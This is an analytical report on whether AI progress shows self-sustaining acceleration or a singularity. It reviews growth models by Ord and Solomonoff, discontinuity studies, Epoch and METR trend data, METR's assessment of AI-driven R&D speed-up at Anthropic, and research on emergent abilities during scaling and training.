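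The equation failed more than sixty years before its predicted singularity because birth rates fell, long before people ran out of room. The population total kept matching the curve well after the feedback had weakened. The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether AI progress is accelerating itself than the level, which can match an accelerating curve long after the acceleration has stopped.

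*Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, in the Tiroler Tageszeitung, quotes the economist Javier Birchenall, who finds nothing wrong with the mathematics. He thinks the mistake was to treat temporary demographic changes as a timeless law. Von Foerster probably didn't believe the forecast literally, since the date he chose was his own 115th birthday. We can't infer from one failed population forecast what AI will do, but it does show that the feedback can end within a few years even after the model has fit two thousand years of data well.

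### Faster than every exponential, with no end date

Ord starts by asking which equations have a singularity at all. Let capability A grow at a rate that depends only on its current level, so that dA/dt = f(A). Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

If f(A) stays positive and this total is finite, A reaches infinity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, the total is exactly 1. For f(A) = A, every doubling takes about 0.69 time units, so A keeps growing but never reaches infinity in finite time.

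Economists usually make f(A) a power of A, as the feedback equation does. With that choice there is nothing between exponential growth and a singularity, since a power of 1 gives the first and a power of 1.001 gives the second. But other functions fall in between. Ord's main example is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

The growth rate here is log A, which keeps rising, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. Yet log A itself grows only exponentially, and the solution is

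$$A(t) = A_0^{\,e^t}$$

If A starts at 10, it reaches about 520 at t = 1, 24 million at t = 2 and 10²⁰ at t = 3. It is still finite at every date, because the blow-up condition shows that A would take infinitely long to reach infinity.

Ord suggests one way AI research could follow this equation. A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from each other. He admits that only a narrow range of conditions would produce this kind of growth. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the singularity back, and a slight increase in the difficulty of research could push growth below exponential. He still thinks this kind of growth is likely because of the time that one round of improvement takes.

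### How long one round takes

In differential equations like the ones above, every improvement feeds back immediately. In practice, developers have to design, train and deploy a system before it can help build its successor. The time for one round of this loop is called the generation time.

Suppose each round adds A² to A. Starting from 1, the successive values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. Each step is finite. If every round takes at least some fixed time T, at most t/T rounds can finish by time t, so A is still finite at that point. A loop with a fixed minimum generation time therefore can't produce a singularity, however fast its steps grow. In Burtsev's model, a delay didn't change the threshold for acceleration, but a delay that can't shrink to zero does rule out a singularity above that threshold.

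Ord proves that a singularity in such a loop requires both that A grow without limit and that the generation times shrink so fast that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. He uses two extreme loops to show that neither condition can make up for the absence of the other.

Whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to how fast it is over any period people care about. In the first loop, round n takes 1/n time units and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, has no finite limit, so there is no singularity. But if A starts at 1, it has 620 digits after four rounds, which take about two time units. In the second loop, round n takes 1/n^1.01 time units and adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches infinity at about t = 101, but A needs nearly nine time units to get from 1 to 10.

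The same contrast appears in a much more familiar setting, in Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's 1985 example. Suppose AI systems take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

$$2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 4$$

The singularity, when computer speed becomes infinite, comes at year 4. If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because new chips take that long to manufacture, the first four doublings still take as long as before. They end at 3.75 years, when computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. After that, growth is exponential, at a steady four doublings a year. Computers are 32 times as fast by year 4 and about 540 million times as fast by year 10.

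Solomonoff's own model was a little different. He let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with c = 1 at the start. R is the yearly spending on AI researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys:

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = 0.173\,c$$

The number 0.173 makes computing power per dollar double every four years if c stays at 1. Combining the two equations gives the y² equation with some added constants:

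$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 0.087\,(c^2 - 1) + R$$

With R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community, and Solomonoff calculates that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years. With R = 0.1 it takes 11.11 years, and with R = 0.01 it takes 21.51. Spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long, because falling prices offset most of the cut. This assumes that prices keep falling exponentially, which Solomonoff called the critical part of the equations. He expected real growth by a factor of at least 100 before the equations failed.

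Ord estimates that generation times range from decades, for a successor to the lithography that prints today's most advanced chips, to months for better training and seconds for changes to the software around a model. The loops that take seconds improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly if the rest stays the same. He finds it plausible that AI would first grow exponentially at the speed of human research, then accelerate as automation shortens generation times, then settle into a faster exponential once they can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

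All of this makes a singularity very hard to recognise in advance. If a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and that pattern continued, it would grow roughly as e to the power 0.05t², where t is in months. This growth accelerates forever but has no singularity, though many people would think it was heading for one. The doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays constant. Ord therefore proposes that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

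### Some infinities are harmless

Some measures can reach infinity without the model failing. Suppose an AI system makes errors on 10% of tasks, and the error rate falls by one percentage point a month. The average number of tasks per error is 10 at the start, 20 after five months, 100 after nine months and infinite after ten. This is the kind of curve that the y² equation produces, but infinity here means only that the system has stopped making errors on those tasks.

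Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, the physics term for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. He thinks METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person, could behave similarly. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still be poor at learning from experience or producing original ideas.

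Switching between a measure A and its logarithm doesn't change whether there is a singularity, because if A reaches infinity on some date, so does log A. The switch does change whether growth is exponential, because if A grows exponentially, log A grows linearly. People who argue over whether AI progress is "exponential" may be arguing about the scale.

### A ceiling changes the end of the curve

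A model can avoid infinity by including a ceiling. Shen (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Single- and Double-Fold Tipping*, a preprint that has not gone through peer review, compares growth with and without one, using the equation

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = F - aX(1 - pX)(1 - qX)$$

X stands for AI capability, and F for an outside push from investment, data and computing power. The constant a sets how strongly the difficulties of AI development hold X back. When F = 0, X has a stable state at 0, an unstable boundary at 1/p and, if q is above zero, a second stable state at 1/q.

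Setting q to zero leaves a quadratic equation with no upper state, so X grows to infinity once F rises past the fold. With q above zero, the equation is cubic, like the one at the start of this report, and X settles on the upper state.

The two versions can look almost the same for a long time. Suppose a = p = 1, X starts at 0, and F stays at 0.3, just past the fold at 0.25. X takes about ten time units to reach 1 and another two to reach 100. If q = 0, it reaches infinity about 0.01 time units later. If q = 0.001, it levels off at 1,000 instead. The curves are nearly identical up to X = 100, so we could infer very little about the height of the ceiling from data on the rise.

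The version with a ceiling also has hysteresis. With a = 1 and Shen's values of p = 2/3 and q = 1/3, X jumps to the upper state when the outside push F rises above about 0.29 and drops back only when F falls below about −0.29. Reversing the jump therefore requires an outside force against AI.

The preprint shows what behavior the equation allows, not where AI is going. Shen took the equation from earlier work in which X was a change in temperature, and says that the new X is not calibrated to any measure of AI. The cubic version levels off because Shen included a term that makes it do so. Determining whether AI development has a fold or a ceiling would require other evidence.

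### How high might the ceiling be?

Almost everyone who writes about these models accepts that growth would level off, but they disagree about where. Ord's list of possible limits covers a very wide range. The limits of physics, or of what any reasoner could work out, may lie many orders of magnitude above present systems. The limits of silicon chips or neural networks would come sooner. A lack of training data, or a flaw in the AI system that starts the process, could stop growth almost at once.

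There is a fairly concrete argument that some abilities will level off early. Much recent progress has come from training AI on problems where a program can check the answer. Ord suggests that where no such check exists, performance might plateau even with unlimited computing power. But AI could still improve very rapidly at mathematics and programming, and a new training method could remove the limit on other abilities.

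AI researchers disagree too. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Sixteen voiced technical doubts about explosive growth, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. When discussing what might hold back automated research, eleven mentioned computing power and five mentioned data, including one who thought data would determine how far self-improvement could go.

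Most participants from leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Both groups have reasons to lean the way they do. One company researcher said that people inside the companies had seen earlier objections turn out to be false. More sceptical participants replied that companies have an incentive to exaggerate because they depend on investors. Academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that talk of an intelligence explosion can damage a researcher's reputation.

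The numbers don't come from a representative sample, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through recommendations from other participants. The interviews are also more than a year old, and the field changes quickly. Participants heard an intelligence explosion defined as self-sustaining, exponential growth, so those who doubted it were doubting something much weaker than a singularity.

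Still, 20 of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Sixteen expressed doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 did both. In 17 of the interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than anyone could understand or control it.

Those two views are consistent, because growth can be too fast even if it is limited. If Solomonoff's example with the three-month floor also has a ceiling at about 1,000 times the starting speed, growth reaches the ceiling after ten doublings. At the original pace of one doubling every two years, that would take 20 years. With the feedback it takes five and a quarter years, even though the growth has no singularity and stops at the ceiling. Ord makes a similar point without any feedback, noting that if AI merely made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Solomonoff,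 who was thinking of a scientific community 100 times its present size, asked his readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers all arriving in a single year.

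## Do records of AI progress show jumps or changes of speed?

Suppose a technology's yearly readings are 100, 110 and 130. If the next reading is 140, the technology jumped once and returned to its old pace of 10 a year. If it is 150, the pace changed to 20 a year and stayed there. If it is 160, the pace is still rising. Self-sustaining acceleration predicts only the third case, but the first three readings are consistent with all three cases.

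*Jolting Technologies* (2025) defines this last pattern strictly, as growth whose rate accelerates. The definition excludes curves such as te^{kt}, whose growth rate, k + 1/t, keeps falling even though the curve pulls further ahead of the exponential e^{kt}.

None of the three patterns is evidence of a second stable state, because a record that only rises can't show whether the technology would stay at its new level if conditions returned to what they were before.

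### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, searched history for jumps to help judge how likely AI is to make one. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers measured a jump in years. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200, which is 100 years of progress at the old pace. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

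AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had at least one of more than a hundred years. Many of these jumps came in sparse or noisy records, where a value far from the trend isn't very surprising. Twelve trends had a jump of more than a hundred years that a researcher also judged to be a clear break with the past, and ten events caused all of these jumps.

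The researchers picked trends they thought might contain jumps. They gathered about ninety suggestions from social media, acquaintances, a cash bounty and image searches for abrupt graphs, then kept the ones with usable data. So 12 in 38 is closer to an upper limit for an ordinary technology than an estimate.

Neither of the two AI trends in the study jumped. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out on the chart. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, was less than ten years ahead of its trend, although that trend covered only two years.

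Whether an invention counts as a jump often depends on what the researchers measured. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight, but they may not have been cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect. The first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message, but it was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

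Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains how gradual progress can produce such a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, similar to the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles required. The first one that could, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liner, so the record rose all at once to reflect the speed aeroplanes had gained since 1903. Someone who had followed the range and speed of aeroplanes could have predicted this.

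Jumps also tend to come with lasting changes of pace. Grace counts 15 trends whose rate of progress changed fairly sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

### The AI record since 2024

Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined benchmark score, sped up around April 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards, though Epoch AI warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. A later Epoch AI analysis finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

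Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares several types of curve by how well each predicts data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of a speed-up: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. For these three, two separate straight lines, one before the break and one after, predict better than the other curves tested, including a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date (a singularity).

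This evidence slightly favours a single change of pace over a pace that keeps rising. Epoch's uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, is nearly seven points wide, which equals half a year of progress at the current pace. Intervals that wide could obscure a slow rise in pace. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* also notes that its method for detecting accelerations looks for one sudden break, when the real change may be gradual.

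METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, grew from about 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to Globaia. In METR's January 2026 table, the horizon doubled about every 196 days over the full series but every 89 days since 2024. Chan and colleagues extrapolate from the recent pace that AI will complete tasks of several months by mid-2028.

That extrapolation goes far beyond what the test can measure. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, the longest tasks METR uses would take a person 16 hours, and METR says it can't estimate longer horizons with them. The best models have now reached that limit, so the series can't currently show whether the doubling time has kept shrinking since early 2026.

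The two series also differ in the size and date of the speed-up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a 90% acceleration of the index in April 2024, but a 40% acceleration of the time horizon in October 2024. Calculated from METR's doubling times, the horizon has grown about 2.2 times as fast since 2024 as over the whole series. Some of this difference probably comes from where each analyst placed the break.

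Epoch points to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as the explanation for the speed-up in 2024. Since they appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability. If this is right, a faster-improving type of system took over the record from a slower-improving one, much as the aeroplane overtook the ocean liner.

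Reasoning models don't quite explain the speedup, though. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend in METR's data starts around February or March 2024. OpenAI didn't release the first reasoning model, o1-preview, until September, and several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend too. Training on human feedback can't explain the speedup either, since OpenAI was already using it in 2022.

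### How steady progress can look sudden

ARC-AGI-3 is a test in which AI systems have to work out unfamiliar interactive environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% by September on a like-for-like basis. At 14 points a year, the Epoch index would have risen by about 7 points over the same period.

These records are compatible, because a test score can't go below 0% or above 100%. Suppose a system's ability, x, rises by exactly one unit a month, and its score on a test is

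$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Over three successive periods of 5.8 months, the score rises from 0.0015% to 0.5%, then to 62.7%, and then to 99.8%. Ability improves by the same amount in each period, but nobody would notice the first rise, and after the third the score is too close to 100% to show further improvement.

How sudden the rise looks depends on the tasks. If they are all about equally hard, a system that can solve one can soon solve most of them, and the score shoots up. A test with a wide range of difficulty gives a gentler curve. Designers also tend to build new tests around tasks that the best systems fail, so a new test usually starts on the flat part of its curve with the steep part still to come. (The same effect matters in the debate about whether larger models acquire abilities suddenly.)

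This calculation shows only that steady progress could have produced the ARC-AGI-3 scores. The index is an imperfect check, because a real leap in one kind of reasoning would barely move a score that combines many benchmarks. A test of a particular ability, such as breaking into computer systems, would be a better guide to that ability than the index, provided the test has enough easy and hard tasks to show gradual change.

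### The choice of scale

Even without a floor or a ceiling, the scale can determine whether progress looks steady or accelerating, as when the same record is plotted as a measure or as its logarithm. Ord gives the example of chess, where a lead of 400 points on the Elo rating scale means ten-to-one odds of beating an opponent. If the best program gains 40 Elo points a year, its progress is linear in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 26% a year, and its probability of winning follows an S-curve.

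The main AI records have the same problem. The Epoch index rises linearly, by 14 points a year, while the time horizon grows exponentially, doubling every 89 days, even though the two cover many of the same models. At these rates, the horizon doubles with about every 3.4 points on the index. Percentage growth in the index is meaningless because the index's zero is arbitrary. It would make AI progress appear to slow down, since 14 points is a smaller share of 150 than of 140.

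*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no scale of general ability has natural units. It compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't the same gain in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Developers also choose benchmarks with current models in mind. The post therefore suggests that the 2024 speed-up in both the index and the time horizon could come from a shared flaw in measurement, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

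The choice of scale also affects how large a jump appears. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship size followed a linear or exponential trend. But the size of British warships, which AI Impacts used as the trend, fits a hyperbola better, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola has a singularity in the late 1860s, where the predicted ship size becomes infinite, but Grace writes that it apparently took about forty years for anyone to build a ship bigger than the *Great Eastern*.

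Some features of a record remain the same when the scale changes. If the pace of progress suddenly doubles, the slope just after the change is twice the slope just before it on every smooth scale, because the conversion stretches both sides equally. A gradual bend, however, can disappear. For example, if x = t², then x speeds up while its square root rises in a straight line. So a sudden change of pace is easier to establish than the steadily rising pace that self-sustaining acceleration would produce. If the break was sudden and the index and the time horizon measure the same ability, they should also show the same proportional speed-up. A 90% change in April and a 40% change in October don't match well, though both estimates are averages over noisy data.

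Money has natural units, but combined revenue can mislead because its growth rate can rise even when each company grows at a steady rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the total grows faster simply because Anthropic's share of it increases.

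Suppose one company earns $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate changes. The combined rate keeps rising towards tenfold and then levels off. A capability index that follows whichever type of model is ahead could show the same pattern.

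### Is AI causing the latest speed-up?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. In November METR published an outside assessment, after 11 weeks of research into the company's internal data and interviews with its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall conclusion that Anthropic now improves its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

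METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, also with a lot of uncertainty. If this means 80% of the extra speed, METR's central estimate is that AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8, so the disagreement with Anthropic's September finding is smaller than it first appears. However, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR found Anthropic's August public risk report had understated the acceleration.

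Anthropic has doubled its pace while Epoch's index keeps rising in a straight line. The two results differ partly because METR counted models that Anthropic hadn't released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could argue for a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading. They also help explain why METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model. A company can also speed up by catching up with its rivals, which wouldn't make the industry's best score rise any faster.

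METR lists reasons to doubt its own estimate. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate real improvement, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Other people can't easily examine the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but finds it "hard to say exactly how much".

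Employees' own estimates are much higher and much less reliable. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into them and partly because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. It also objected that the report's argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

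Even if METR is right that the pace has doubled, this could be a one-off boost. Suppose that L = B = 1 in the feedback equation and that research labour triples each year, so that software also improves threefold a year. If new AI tools suddenly double the effective labour and then stop improving, the growth rate of software doubles at once. But faster progress makes new ideas harder to find sooner, so the growth rate falls to 1.4 times its old value after six months, 1.2 times after a year and 1.06 times after two. The pace stays doubled only if AI's contribution keeps growing. METR thinks that it is growing. It also saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that judgement.

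### Separating feedback from spending

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. This rules out an important alternative explanation, but Anthropic's compute was still growing, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if it would continue without such growth. AI could be increasing the progress made with a given amount of compute while progress still depends on adding more compute every year.

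Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power for running AI systems that do research. Economists could then estimate how much each contributes to progress, which they can't do if they know only that total spending and capability both rose. Chan and colleagues also want companies to report the share of research contributions that AI systems produce and the rate at which algorithms become more efficient.

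Efficiency is an especially useful measure because it avoids the problem of scale. Researchers can measure how much computing power it takes to match the score of last year's model, rather than how many points better a new model is. If that amount falls by half, then by half again in less time, the acceleration doesn't depend on anyone's choice of units. Researchers would still have to repeat the test at several levels of ability, since the computing power needed for old results may be falling faster than new results become possible.

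The clearest evidence would come from periods when the inputs changed separately, such as a year when a company's budget for chips and staff levels off while AI does a growing share of its research. If efficiency gains keep speeding up, feedback is the likely cause, and if they slow down, the company had been relying on its growing budget. Comparing two companies with similar computing power but different amounts of AI in their research would give weaker evidence, because the companies also differ in other ways.

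## Do abilities appear suddenly as models are scaled up?

A record of the best AI systems reflects many changes at once, including new training methods, better data and more chips. Researchers can better isolate the effect of size by comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. Size usually means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which are unrelated to control parameters.

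*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects surprising results from families of models of different sizes, and calls an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Its main examples are eight tests on which models did no better than chance up to some size and much better beyond it. On a test of short sums, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA until 68 billion. On another test, where a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 still did no better than chance at 175 billion. GPT-3's developers thought its design or training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and without the design changes they had suggested.

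Wei and colleagues called this pattern a phase transition and said nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from smaller models. They didn't claim that each ability needs a fixed size. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks where larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 were close to guessing, perhaps because PaLM had better training data. The charts also have large gaps between model sizes. PaLM's next size up from 62 billion was 540 billion, so its score on the word-meaning test could have risen gradually somewhere between the two.

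### All-or-nothing scores

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, the test gives credit only if all 20 are right, and errors are independent. A model that gets each token right with probability p succeeds with probability p²⁰.

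| Accuracy per token | Average mistakes in 20 tokens | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

Suppose each answer on a test has 20 independent steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. Raising the model's accuracy per step from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the number of mistakes but adds only 11 percentage points to its test score. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 46 points. At 0.70, the model gets only 0.08% of answers right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test 92% of the time.

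Real errors aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but GPT-3's results roughly follow this pattern. They tested the GPT-3 models then open to the public, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with size. They also added many more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. However, they had only four model sizes, spread over a 500-fold range, so their results are weak evidence of smoothness, just as results from PaLM's sizes are weak evidence of a jump.

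Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two scores, exact match and multiple choice. This doesn't mean that 92% of them disappear under a different score. They also created jumps on purpose. A family of networks that got steadily better at recognising single images seemed to gain an ability suddenly when the researchers counted a success only if a network got every image in a set right.

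Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answers rose with model size, even while their test scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring didn't fully explain the jumps, because jumps also appear on multiple-choice tests, which don't require the model to get a long answer right. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some claimed emergent abilities are mirages, and they say large models may still have real ones.

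### Thresholds that survive a change of score

On a multiple-choice question, a model gets credit if it gives the right option the highest probability. If that probability rises from 0.29 to 0.31 while the leading wrong option falls from 0.31 to 0.29, the score goes from 0 to 1. This explains a jump on one question, but the average over many questions jumps only if many of them switch from wrong to right at about the same model size.

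To test whether such jumps were real, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. This score adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a better grasp of the task. A model that guesses by giving four options equal probability scores 0.75. A model that puts 0.7 on a random option and 0.1 on each of the others is also guessing, and is also right a quarter of the time, but its average score is 1.02. Its score could improve smoothly from 1.02 to 0.75 if it became less overconfident, even if it got no better at identifying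 the right answer.

Du and colleagues compared test results with training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token in its training text. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters and gave them 12 tests in English and Chinese. Models with the same loss got about the same results, whatever their size. On eight tests, performance improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contain exam questions or maths word problems, models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold remained for the exam questions when Du and colleagues measured the probability that models gave to the right option.

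This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain everything, but it shows a sharp bend in the curve rather than a jump. Past the threshold, performance "gradually climbs" as the loss falls. Du and colleagues also didn't repeat the maths tests with a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring could still explain those results. The figure of 2.2 doesn't apply to other models, because loss depends on the training text and how a developer divides it into tokens.

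Another possible explanation is that models already have some of the knowledge and suddenly learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. Two of Du and colleagues' results count against this. A reading test with a similar format improved steadily from the start, and the maths problems, which aren't multiple choice, had about the same threshold as the exams. Du and colleagues think the four tests are simply harder.

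### Models of the same size can differ

Most scaling charts show a single training run at each model size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets a model's starting values and the order of its training data.

In Zhao and colleagues' main experiment, models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. With 200 seeds at each model size, the runs often split into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size. The two groups remained when they replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error.

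Variation between training runs could produce the jumps on earlier charts. Suppose the share of runs that succeed is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. The average rises steadily, but someone who trains one model at each size sees only a success or a failure at each. Their chart will probably contain a jump, and its position will depend partly on luck. The difference between the models on either side of the jump is real, but a model doesn't need to reach a particular size to succeed.

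One part of the change was also sudden across model sizes. Highly successful runs first appeared when models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer, well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. But layers come in whole numbers, so the experiment can't show how sharp the change between two and three layers is.

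Because Zhao and colleagues couldn't afford to train large models this many times, they took two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset their final layers to random values and retrained each one 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the new training data, the smaller model's runs split into a group that scored near 0% on an exam test and a group that scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The larger model's runs all scored around 25% or higher. This experiment mostly measures whether a model relearns to answer in the right format, so it is weaker evidence about how large models first acquire knowledge.

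If runs under the same conditions reach different outcomes because they started from different points, this looks like two basins of attraction. But to call the outcomes attractors, researchers would also have to show that a trained model returns to the same outcome after a small disturbance. The failed runs may also have only needed more time.

### Sudden learning during training

The timing of learning varies a lot. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size and copies saved throughout training. On a task that requires repeating an earlier sequence, the probability that a model gave to the right token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The rise came at random points in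 training. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never learned it.

Random timing would explain why the share of successful runs rises gradually with size, even though each model learns the skill suddenly. Suppose a model has the same small chance of learning the skill at every training step, and larger size only shortens the average wait. If that wait is twice as long as the training run, 39% of models learn the skill before training ends. The share rises to 63% if the wait is as long as the run, and to 95% if it is a third as long.

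Baherwani and colleagues also identified what changed inside the models. A language model contains many attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. When the skill appeared, several heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating it on the relevant tokens. Copying the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the version of the model saved just before the change gave that version most of the skill. This is strong evidence of a real internal change, but only for elementary skills in models with under a billion parameters.

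The best-known example of a sudden change during training is the formation of induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make the model more likely to repeat whatever came after it. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2022 study of 34 models by Olsson and colleagues. All the models with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Before the change, having more of a text to read improved their predictions by less than 0.15 nats, a unit of loss. Afterwards it improved them by about 0.4 nats, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about 1.5. Models of different sizes changed at a similar point in training, so the ability appeared suddenly as training progressed, not as models were scaled up.

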